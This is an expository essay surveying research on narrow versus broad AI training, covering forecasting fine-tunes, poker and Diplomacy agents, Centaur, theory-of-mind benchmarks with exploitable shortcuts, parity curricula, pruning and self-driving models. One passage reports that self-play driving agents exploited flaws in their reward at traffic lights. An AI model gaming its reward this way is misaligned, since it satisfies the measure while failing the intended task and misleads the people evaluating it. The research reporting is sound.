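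I think that overstates what the model learned, because training on wrong answers can destroy an ability the model already had. In a separate experiment on the same benchmark, the original model scored 35 percent. Copies trained on correct examples of each task scored up to 69 percent, while copies trained on wrong ones lost most of the original's ability and scored 3 percent. The two experiments used different procedures, so the 35 and the 40 percent aren't directly comparable, but the original could clearly solve many such tasks when its answers were in the right form. A fairer control would teach the format using the original model's own answers.

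Format matters in forecasting too. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on about 2,100 questions. The trained model scored slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256, where lower is better), and the share of questions it answered rose from 79 to almost 100 percent. Under the scoring rule that Turtel and colleagues used, a missing forecast counts as 0.25. A model that scores 0.20 on the questions it answers but skips 21 percent of them would therefore score 0.21 overall, and could improve to 0.20 just by answering the rest equally well. *Do Your Own Research* reports that the model improved most, and most reliably, in calibration and in the share of questions answered, which suggests that it mostly learned to express what it could already work out.

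The office-work study fits the same pattern. The original model already ran formal tests in over a third of its software tasks, so the trained model was using an existing skill more often. But Ritchie and colleagues report only single attempts at each task, so their results don't show how many of the newly solved tasks the original model could have solved with repeated attempts.

### What narrow training can damage

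Training a language model on a narrow objective can weaken its other abilities, because fine-tuning changes the weights those abilities depend on and the objective doesn't penalise losses it never tests. In Turtel and colleagues' study, the reward depended only on the forecast. When they trained a model without extra safeguards, some of its reasoning mixed Chinese with English or turned into ungrammatical fragments. Adding penalties for gibberish, text in the wrong language and missing explanations reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

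Developers often limit the damage by penalising the model for moving too far from the original. The training objective then becomes

average reward − β · D(new‖original)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output distributions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues both used such a penalty. Another common method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Ritchie and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used this method.

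Whether training on narrow data causes forgetting also depends on the form of the training target. Zhang and colleagues used the same scenarios to train one model to reproduce the full distribution of answers and another to give only the average answer. The Llama model trained on full distributions became slightly more accurate on all five general multiple-choice tests, while the one trained on averages became slightly less accurate on all five. On HellaSwag, for example, the model trained on averages fell from 63.6 to 61.6 percent.

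An overall gain can also hide losses. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model trained on office work solved 77 tasks that the original had failed. Its net gain was about 42 of the 731 tasks, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. Some changes in both directions are normal for difficult tasks, and these failures don't show that the model forgot any particular fact. Training on harmful examples can have more serious side effects, because bad behaviour can spread beyond the task.

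Returns are a particularly poor target because they contain so little predictable information that noise would drive most of each adjustment to the weights. The safest way to build a market predictor from a language model may be to leave the model's weights unchanged, as *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* does.

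## Predicting people and reasoning about minds

Researchers have also trained systems more directly on people's behaviour, using games against opponents, records of choices in psychology experiments, and questions about what characters in a story believe. Knowing something about people helps with each of these tasks, but a system can often do well with much less of that knowledge than a person would use.

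### What a poker strategy must represent

Poker seems to require theory of mind, because players hide their cards and bluff. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* reports that it played 10,000 hands against five of them over 12 days and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind, the forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes, per hand. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself. Carnegie Mellon University explains that this produced a "blueprint" strategy, which the program used for the first round of betting. In later rounds, it looked a few moves ahead to find a better strategy.

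A simplified final bet shows what a good strategy has to take into account. Suppose the pot holds $100, and 40 percent of the hands a player might have are strong. She bets $100 with every strong hand and with a third of her weak ones. She therefore bets with a strong hand 40 percent of the time and bluffs 20 percent of the time, so an opponent who sees her bet should put the chance of a strong hand at

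0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3

If he calls, he loses $100 against a strong hand and wins $200 against a bluff. His average gain is (1/3 × 200) − (2/3 × 100) = 0, the same as if he folds. If she bluffed more often, he could profit by always calling, and if she bluffed less often, he could safely fold every time.

Her strategy has to represent how likely each of his possible hands is, how his bets change those probabilities, and what her own bets reveal to him. This last part resembles reasoning about another person's beliefs, but the beliefs concern only which of 1,225 pairs of cards someone might hold. The calculation is the same for every opponent, whether he is timid, tired or angry about the last hand.

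Knowing the opponent's tendencies would still earn her money. If he folds 70 percent of the time, a bluff wins $100 with probability 0.7 and loses $100 with probability 0.3, for an average gain of $40, so she should bluff with every weak hand. According to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Pluribus doesn't adapt its strategy to the tendencies it observes in opponents, because a player who departs from a balanced strategy to exploit someone can usually be exploited in turn, and because existing methods need too many hands to learn an opponent's weaknesses.

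Pluribus does allow for some variety when it looks ahead. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, it limits each simulated player beyond the next few moves to four strategies, the blueprint and three others biased towards folding, calling or raising. The chess model's estimate of players' skill, described earlier, is a richer picture of an opponent in that it depends on how the particular game has gone.

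### Cooperation without words

A balanced strategy is not enough in games where players also have to cooperate. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory by forming and breaking alliances. In the "no-press" version they can't exchange messages, so they can show their intentions only through their moves. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to imitate players in more than 150,000 human games, then trained a second version further by self-play. Both versions beat popular rule-based programs.

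Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that self-play alone isn't enough for the best results when an agent has to cooperate with people. Agents that practise only with each other may develop habits that human partners don't share, much as a driver who learned on the left side of the road would do badly in a country that drives on the right. Their method therefore rewards good results but penalises moves that depart from a model of human play. In the simplest form of this idea, the agent chooses move a with a probability proportional to

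h(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where h(a) is the probability that a human would choose the move, Q(a) is its expected value to the agent, and λ sets how closely the agent follows human habits. Suppose people in a certain position support their ally 90 percent of the time and attack 10 percent of the time, and attacking is worth one point more. With λ = 1, the agent attacks 23 percent of the time. With λ = 0.25, it attacks 86 percent of the time.

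Bakhtin and colleagues tested two such agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Both agents averaged higher scores than every human who played more than two games. They succeeded using a model of how people in general play, comparable to the order-flow network's estimate of the mix of traders.

None of this training involved words. Meta's Cicero (2022) played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages, but its developers had to start with a language model pretrained on internet text, which they fine-tuned on messages from human games. A separate planning system chose the moves and determined what the messages should propose. So Cicero doesn't show that strategic competition produces language skill, even though negotiation would have rewarded it.

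### Predicting recorded choices

A model can also learn about people by predicting what they did. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on over 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. The model reads a plain-language account of the experiment, including the instructions and what the participant has done so far, and predicts the next choice. For example, if a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees how much each one pays, the model estimates how likely she is to stay with the better machine or try the other one again.

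The researchers tested Centaur in increasingly unfamiliar situations. They began with new participants in experiments the model had seen in training, where a model of how people generally behave could be enough. They also changed the cover story but kept the underlying problem, as one might by replacing slot machines with fishing spots. The hardest tests used tasks that weren't in the training data. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the unmodified Llama in all three kinds of test, so training on the choice data must have helped.

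Centaur's gain more likely comes from learning patterns in human behavior that many experiments share, such as how often people explore or how strongly they react to a recent loss, than from familiarity with the format alone. The unmodified model also sees examples of what to predict, because each account contains the participant's earlier choices.

However, Centaur's ability to read the instructions came mostly from Llama. Ten million choices between two options carry at most 10 million bits. That is far more than six decades of monthly stock returns carry, but about 11,000 times less than Radford and colleagues' network got from the text of product reviews. The choices also come with little variety of language, because everyone in an experiment reads much the same instructions. Researchers could measure Llama's contribution by training an identical network from random weights on the same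 choices. That network might predict new participants in familiar experiments fairly well, but it would have great difficulty predicting choices in a new task from its description alone.

Critics have objected mainly to the claim that Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people make their choices. The same method could fit any data with regular patterns, including data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. On this view, Centaur's supporters assume functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is roughly the idea that playing the right role is enough to make something a mental state.

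These objections aren't about the accuracy of the predictions. The tests on new tasks partly answer the charge that Centaur merely fits regular data, because a list of patterns from old experiments wouldn't necessarily help with a new one. But success on a new task might also depend on text about human behavior in Llama's training data. And as with the four headlines, Centaur can predict what participants will do without distinguishing one who tries the neglected slot machine because she thinks its payouts have improved from one who is merely bored, if both then behave the same way.

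### False-belief tests

Psychologists have a more direct test of theory of mind. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. To answer correctly, a child has to keep Sally's belief separate from the marble's true location. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this ability typically develops between ages three and seven.

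A question about what Sally believes is first-order, and a question about what Anne thinks Sally believes is second-order. Some tests for language models go up to the fourth order.

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested in the title of a paper that theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged" in large language models. Tomer Ullman replied the same year that trivial changes to the test stories made GPT-3 fail. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 came close to human performance in that study and several others. High scores on well-known tests didn't settle the dispute, because the pretraining data could have included the tests and, for later models, Ullman's changes too.

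De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote 14 new problems based on Ullman's changes. In one, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label, then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". When asked what Jake believes is in the box, Anthropic's Claude, with its reasoning turned off, answered shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, citing the fact that Jake had packed the box himself.

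Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning turned on and 7 without it, and scored zero on the same four problems either way. In one of them, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But someone who pictured the room would realise that the flower is in plain view when Adu returns. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't visualise the scene. Claude may also have recognised a familiar kind of story and given its usual answer. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new form of social reasoning.

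Language models' ability to reason about minds most likely comes from pretraining on text, which often describes what people believe and then what they do. Such training might teach language and social reasoning together. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that language models use partly shared mechanisms to reason about minds and to work out what a speaker means in context.

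### Training on false-belief tests

If these tests measure theory of mind, rewarding correct answers to them might teach it. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen models of several sizes on 3,200 questions from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, two collections of computer-generated stories. The training questions went up to the third order. On fourth-order questions, accuracy rose from 18 to 94.5 percent for one model with 7 billion weights, and from 24 to 86 percent for a model with only 0.5 billion. Both models also improved on ToMi, another collection of stories.

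But the smaller models reached these scores with very little visible reasoning. One with 1.5 billion weights shortened its answers by 88 percent while its accuracy on Hi-ToM roughly doubled. Models that only learned to copy correct answers, without writing out any reasoning, did about as well as those trained by reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues suspected that the tests could be solved without keeping track of what anyone believes.

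Sarangi and Salam (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on three collections, then tested it on others. The table compares the original model, prompted to reason step by step, with the model trained on all three collections.

| Test | Used in training | Original | Trained |
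|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | yes | 44.4% | 81.2% |
| FANToM, yes-or-no questions | yes | 27.0% | 92.0% |
| ExploreToM | yes | 57.5% | 81.1% |
| FANToM, listing characters who know a fact or can answer a question | no | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| OpenToM | no | 59.2% | 59.4% |

The FANToM results are especially informative because both kinds of question use the same conversations. A model that had learned to represent what each character knows should have been able to list which characters know a particular fact.

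Training also reversed the usual order of difficulty. The original model was better at first-order questions than at fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders of Hi-ToM, it answered 73 percent of first-order questions correctly and 94 percent of fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. Training only on fourth-order questions lowered accuracy on first-order ones from 66 to 35 percent.

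*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple rule correctly answers 95 percent of the questions in Hi-ToM, and 99 percent of those with three or four nested beliefs. If a question asks where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks the tangerine is, the rule is to ignore Chloe and Lily and answer with the place where the tangerine was when Oliver left the room. The paper found shortcuts in four of the eight collections it examined: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi.

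This largely explains the disagreement. All the tests on which Lu and colleagues reported wider improvement came from collections with shortcuts. Sarangi and Salam also trained their models on such collections but tested them on OpenToM, in which Zhong and colleagues found no shortcuts.

Zhong and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning on OpenToM itself. Its accuracy rose from 46 to 89 percent, compared with 83 percent for a model trained to copy the answers. They also tested whether the improvement transferred to two other collections.

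| Training | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Copying the answers in OpenToM | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenToM | 70.4% | 71.0% |

So some of the skill transferred. But the model gained 43 points on OpenToM and only 3 on ToMATO, which, unlike OpenToM, has no known shortcuts. A different test gives better evidence that the model had learned to reason about beliefs. After training on first-order questions alone, its accuracy on second-order questions from OpenToM rose from 46 to 74 percent. When small changes to a story, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", reversed the correct answer, its accuracy on OpenToM fell by only 8 points, compared with 17 for the model trained to copy answers.

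### Harder questions and better reasoning

In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent shortcuts by having experts write 800 harder questions. In one example, Grimmo, a robot who lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human, holds out his arms and slowly spins. The reader must decide whether he is imitating a cloud, a planet, a dancer or a glowing mushroom. The word "spins" suggests a dancer or a planet, but the mushroom is the only one he could have seen. Human experts answered nearly 90 percent of such questions correctly, while leading models from 2025 scored below 61 percent.

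The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 700 of the questions. In one version, they rewarded only correct answers and the required format. In another, they also rewarded reasoning that moved in order from clues in the story to the characters' mental states and goals, stayed true to the story, and was neither too long nor repetitive. Other language models judged the reasoning or helped create those judgements. The table gives the results for a model with 8 billion weights on six tests that weren't part of the training.

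| Test | Original | Rewarded for answers | Also rewarded for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM (mental states and behaviour) | 61.8% | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 68.8% | 88.9% | 87.6% |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 59.2% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 55.0% | 62.3% | 70.8% |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46.6% | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 77.3% | 77.7% | 77.5% |

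The transfer was wider than in the earlier studies but very uneven. The model improved greatly on SimpleToM and hardly at all on SocialIQA. The original model had scored 79.3 percent on MotiveBench with its reasoning turned off, so part of the gain there came from repairing a weakness in how it reasoned. Most of this model's improvement came from rewarding correct answers to hard questions. The additional rewards for reasoning mattered more for a smaller model with 4 billion weights.

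As with the forecasting questions, the correct answers contained too little information (at most 1,400 bits, if every question has four options) to teach a model about emotions, motives and white lies. The training must instead have improved how the model used knowledge from pretraining. The same applies to the other studies of reinforcement learning on these tests, because they all began with pretrained language models.

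### Whether longer reasoning helps

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that reason at length before answering score higher on theory-of-mind tests. In each pair of scores below, the second belongs to the reasoning model. The Qwen pairs use the same weights with reasoning off and on.

| Models | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
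| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

Reasoning improved performance on ToMBench, reduced it slightly or moderately on ToMATO, and had mixed effects on Hi-ToM. When Gong and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting, its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8 to 69.3 percent. They conclude that long deliberation often harms social reasoning, perhaps because a model can't check its conclusions about beliefs as it can check a calculation.

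Part of the effect may simply come from answers being cut off. The researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM clustered at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so some of them may be unfinished answers. This would also help explain why Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

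Reasoning models also seemed to rely too much on the answer options. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 54.9 to 69.1 percent when the options were removed, although this usually makes a test harder. With the options visible, the models often looked for reasons to choose one of them instead of working through the story.

Reasoning is more clearly useful when models practise it on social questions. In Zhong and colleagues' study, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering scored 89 percent on OpenToM, while one trained to answer immediately scored 79 percent. But more reasoning wasn't always better. When Wu and colleagues removed their reward for concise reasoning, the larger model's reasoning became about 250 percent longer and its Hi-ToM score fell by 8 points.

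Models may also work out what a character believes but fail to use it. Wu and colleagues' results show that this gap can be large. GPT-5's score on SimpleToM rose from 73.6 to 99.2 percent when the prompt drew attention to the characters' mental states. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by training models to write short if-then rules linking what someone has seen to what they will do. On four tests, this worked better than prompting, copying correct answers or ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

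Models that score well on story-based tests may not make good decisions in real interactions. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that neither larger models nor standard ways of improving reasoning reliably improve strategic behaviour towards others. Training on interactions may work better. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained models with 4 billion weights in six kinds of negotiation and coordination, and found that some of the skill carried over between them. Further training on examples of inferring the other side's state of mind, choosing an action and anticipating the response improved both negotiation and scores on theory-of-mind tests. Of the abilities measured, predicting the other side's next action was most closely associated with success in negotiation.

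## When a narrow skill needs broad training

Most of the systems described so far that can read text or reason about people began with broad pretraining. A system with only one narrow task might not need it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the best models for mathematics and programming also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. They tested whether that breadth can be necessary for the narrow skill, using a task simple enough to control completely.

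### Learning a combination from its parts

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network reads the bits 1 0 1 1 0 1. In task A, the answer is the parity of the first two bits, which is 1. In task B, it is the parity of the fourth and sixth bits, which is 0. In the combined task, it is the parity of those four bits, which is 1. Extra input bits tell the network which task to do, but it has to learn from examples which bits each task uses.

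Michaud and colleagues used four simple tasks, each depending on four of 64 bits, and a combined task depending on all 16 relevant bits. They trained 40 small networks on equal numbers of examples of all five tasks. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 had learned the combined task, most of them in fewer than 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone. None learned it within 2 billion examples, even though all of their examples were of that task, compared with a fifth in the mixture.

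Parity is hard to learn because partial progress doesn't improve the answers. Changing any one of the 16 bits reverses the correct answer, so a network that has found 15 of them still does no better than chance. Training works by small improvements, and there are almost none to follow until the network has found all 16. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64 but only 635,376 ways to choose four, so the network can learn the simple tasks. Once it has, it can solve the combined task by taking the parity of four answers it already has. The simple tasks therefore act as a curriculum, even though nobody arranged them in order.

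The examples contain plenty of information, since a program that treated them as a system of equations could identify the 16 bits from fewer than 100 examples. The obstacle is the training method, whereas monthly stock returns contain too little information for any method to work.

Other experiments have found similar effects. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reports that transformers needed about a million examples to learn a small parity task directly, but about 200 with either of two curricula. Easier tasks aren't always enough. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), models that moved through 20 stages of increasingly long parities got steadily worse if they had to answer immediately, but remained almost perfect if they could also produce more intermediate steps at each stage. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and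 Testing* (2025) shows theoretically that a learner may be able to learn some kinds of rules efficiently from one distribution of examples but not from the one it will be tested on.

Michaud and colleagues caution that their task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. The training was also "broad" only in a limited sense, because the additional tasks were the exact components of the combined one. The experiment is therefore not evidence that training on unrelated material would help a network learn parity faster.

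### Which skills help one another

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, looked for such dependencies in real text. They say that skill A helps skill B if a model trained on an even mixture of both needs no more total data to learn B than a model trained on B alone. The test is demanding because each example of A replaces an example of B.

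A model trained equally on writing and answering questions, in both Spanish and English, had a 4.1 percent lower loss on writing Spanish questions than a model trained only on that task, despite seeing a quarter as many examples of it. It isn't always obvious which skills will help. In an addition task, a model learned to predict the ones digit in 32 percent fewer steps when it was also trained to predict the tens digit, though the ones digit doesn't depend on the tens.

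The share of possible helpful links that Chen and colleagues found varied greatly between collections. They found 42.7 percent between task categories in Natural Instructions, a set of language exercises. They found only 3.9 percent between sources in Pile of Law, a collection of legal texts, so training on one source rarely helped with another. They found 97.4 percent between instruction types in a dataset called Alpaca, but this may be weak evidence about skills, since a random division of the data would also produce links almost everywhere.

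These effects are much smaller than the difference between 27 networks and none. The models had also already trained on general text, so the study measures how much additional breadth helps models whose training was already broad.

### Cutting a broad network down to one skill

Even if a skill needs broad training, the finished system might not have to stay broad. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and their combination, then tried to keep one combination and remove the other. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the wanted task, then pruned (deleted) the neurons that mattered least. A little retraining then restored the wanted skill.

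However, they could often restore some of the unwanted skill too. The two skills were entangled, meaning they relied on some of the same neurons, so it was impossible to separate them completely. The degree of entanglement depended on the random numbers used in each run, even when networks had the same design and training tasks.

Further training on the wanted task helped when they added this penalty to the loss:

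R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains the weights into and out of one neuron. The penalty pulls a neuron's weights towards zero with the same force however small they are, so neurons that the wanted task doesn't need end up with all their weights at zero. After this training, the researchers could no longer restore the unwanted combination at any level of pruning.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned a version of Llama with about a billion weights to specialise it in Python code. In tentative results, pruning and retraining took less data to reach the same loss than training an equally small network from scratch. But deleting parts of the network at random eventually worked as well as choosing them carefully, which suggests that no separate set of neurons handles Python. They didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so their other abilities may have survived.

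Whether this approach can work in general depends on how a language model's ability is made up. If it is a large collection of separate mechanisms, engineers should be able to transfer the ones a task needs into a small network. If it comes from a single general method, a narrow system may never be as strong as a broad one. Entanglement doesn't prove that there is a single method, because separate mechanisms can share neurons.

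### Specialists without language

Some specialist systems do very well without any text. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, using only the rules and the results of its games. Self-play provides its own curriculum, because the opponent starts out weak and improves at the same rate as the learner. But according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), it takes billions of steps to match or exceed human performance.

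Predicting the shapes of proteins is another example. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, the model that transformed this field, on protein sequences and structures, not on the scientific literature about proteins (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*).

Driving is a harder test because it involves other people. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies Waymo models that predict how road users will move. The input is five seconds of the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, along with the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. The model predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users, one movement token at a time, and is trained with the same loss as a language model. The researchers used 447,000 hours of driving for training. Larger models with more training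 predicted better and drove better in simulation. This objective requires only a model of how pedestrians tend to behave as a population.

Such systems still need varied training within their own domain. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), drivers trained by self-play on 10 maps scored 0.312, while those trained on 50,000 scored 0.908. The at-fault collision rate fell from 46.2 to 4.9 percent. Variety had a similar effect in Acero's simulated markets.

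Drivers trained through self-play also need a reward that captures good driving, which is harder to define than winning at chess. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes drivers trained only on a map of Tartu, in Estonia. They almost always turned from the correct lane, but they ignored stop signs, exploited flaws in the reward at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate.

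Michaud and colleagues cite self-driving cars as systems that don't need training on a broad collection of text, which is true of the motion models but no longer of Waymo's whole system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), one component combines camera, laser and radar data to react quickly. Waymo trained a second component using Google's Gemini model, and it uses general knowledge to interpret rare scenes. In *BLUE* (2026), Ling, Yang and colleagues found that language matters on only a small fraction of test routes, but can make the driving on those routes much better or worse.

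### The argument for training on a domain's own records

Vandeventer and colleagues argue that fields such as insurance, medicine and network security need models trained directly on their numerical records, with a language model serving only as the interface. Text describes those records, and descriptions leave things out. Suppose a question has m possible answers and a description leaves η bits of uncertainty about the right one. Any model that sees only the description must then be wrong with a probability of at least

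(η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

For example, an insurer's losses might take any of 1,000 values, and a report that they "rose sharply" might leave 5 bits of uncertainty about the exact figure. A model that is given only the report will get the figure wrong at least 40 percent of the time, however large the model is.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to any incomplete record, including a numerical one. For example, the prices from the day of the tariff rumour don't contain the interview behind it. The theorem supports using whichever data contain the answer, which for some questions means text.

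The theorem also doesn't apply when a language model sees the records themselves, in its prompt or through fine-tuning. Vandeventer and colleagues reply that large records don't fit in a prompt and that pretraining on prose gives a model the wrong tendencies for numerical data. These may be real weaknesses, but they are claims about performance and need to be tested by experiment. The portfolio study described earlier offers some support, since embeddings learned from investors' holdings did better than those from language models.

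Their main evidence is a system that detects intruders in a computer network and uses a language model only to write the reports. In tests, 91 percent of its detections were correct, and it found 87 percent of the malicious events. But they compare it with other specialised detectors, not with a language model making the decisions. The system also performs a single task, whereas they advocate models that cover a whole domain. All three researchers are affiliated with a company that develops such models. Much of the rest of their case concerns whether an auditor can reproduce and trace a model's outputs, which matters in insurance but doesn't show how much skill narrow training can produce.

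### When breadth is needed

The successful specialists have three advantages. Their data are plentiful and cover the situations they will face. Their feedback is clear, because a game has a definite result and sensors record where a car actually went. They also need little knowledge from outside the domain, since a chess position contains everything that determines the best move. Rare road scenes provide little data and require more outside knowledge, so Waymo uses a model with general knowledge for them.

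The parity experiment seems to be a counterexample. The networks trained on the combination alone failed despite having unlimited data, perfectly accurate answers and no need for outside knowledge. Clean feedback must therefore include both correct answers and a score that improves slightly whenever the system does, just as a slightly better chess player wins more games.

| Task | Data | Feedback | Outside knowledge |
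|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, shogi and Go | unlimited through self-play | clear results | none |
| Ordinary driving | hundreds of thousands of hours | movements seconds later | little |
| Rare road scenes | few examples of each | movements seconds later | often useful |
| Combined parity alone | unlimited | accurate, but no credit for partial progress | none |
| Trading over seconds | very plentiful for active stocks | noisy but fast and frequent | little |
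| Market forecasts over months | few separate periods | late and very noisy | a great deal |

Trading over seconds comes fairly close to the conditions in which specialists succeed. In *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?*, Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues (2022) forecast the returns of 101 large American stocks using only recent trades and quotes. For the median stock, forecasts five seconds ahead had an R² of 10.5 percent. By the formula used earlier for monthly returns, this is 0.08 bits per forecast. A trading day contains 4,680 five-second periods, so one stock provides roughly 370 bits a day, and in about 35 days as much information as six decades of monthly returns on thousands of stocks. These estimates are rough because returns over a few seconds don't follow a bell curve.

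Outside knowledge matters little at this speed, because facts about a company rarely change within seconds. The best predictors of returns included recent price movements and the balance between buying and selling. But according to *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* (2022), thinning out a rarely traded stock's records could leave too little data to train a neural network.

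The advantage fades quickly. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues found that returns stopped being predictable within five minutes. In *Price predictability at ultra-high frequency*, Shternshis and Marmi (2023) found that prices look more random over longer runs of transactions.

Forecasts over months meet none of the conditions. Sixty years contain only 720 months, and patterns from the earlier ones may no longer hold. Each return is a weak signal that arrives late and reflects everything else that happened in the meantime. Over months, prices also respond to elections, wars and court rulings, which a forecaster has to learn about from other data, as the fine-tuned forecasters described earlier did in pretraining. General knowledge solves that problem, but it can't add months to the record or make the returns less noisy, so even a very knowledgeable model may forecast returns badly.

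## Forecasts about narrow systems, tested

Long before anyone could probe a neural network, people were forecasting how far a narrow skill would generalize. Some expected that a program could master a hard task only by becoming generally intelligent. Others expected capable systems to remain limited to their tasks, and a few researchers have proposed making AI safer by keeping it from learning about people.

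### Chess and general intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program might someday be able to beat any human at chess, but only if it had general intelligence. He thought such a program might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Hofstadter assumed that great chess depends on abilities people also use elsewhere, so a program couldn't master the game without becoming capable in other areas too.

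IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. After an earlier match, which Kasparov won, the computer scientist Ernest Davis had already called the forecast disproved in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Deep Blue couldn't talk about poetry or even answer simple questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one.

Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about the importance of abstract reasoning. Kasparov had won the earlier match by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak and exploiting it. He lost the rematch, but Davis had expected anyone who can reason abstractly to remain far more adaptable than a program that can't, even if the program won at chess. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a chess position in which White has extra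 pieces that can't accomplish anything. The game is an obvious draw to a human player, but the chess program Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search gets close enough to detect the draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies when neither side has captured anything or moved a pawn for fifty moves.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a special-purpose algorithm had been enough for chess. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, he lists chess programs, calculators and the sonar of bats as examples of superhuman performance in a narrow domain. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* went further and argued that such successes should make general intelligence seem less feasible, because researchers had made great progress on narrow tasks and very little on general ones. That inference hasn't held up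 well. Deep Blue showed how little chess requires, but it wasn't evidence about what a system could learn from broader data, and language models later learned a great deal from text.

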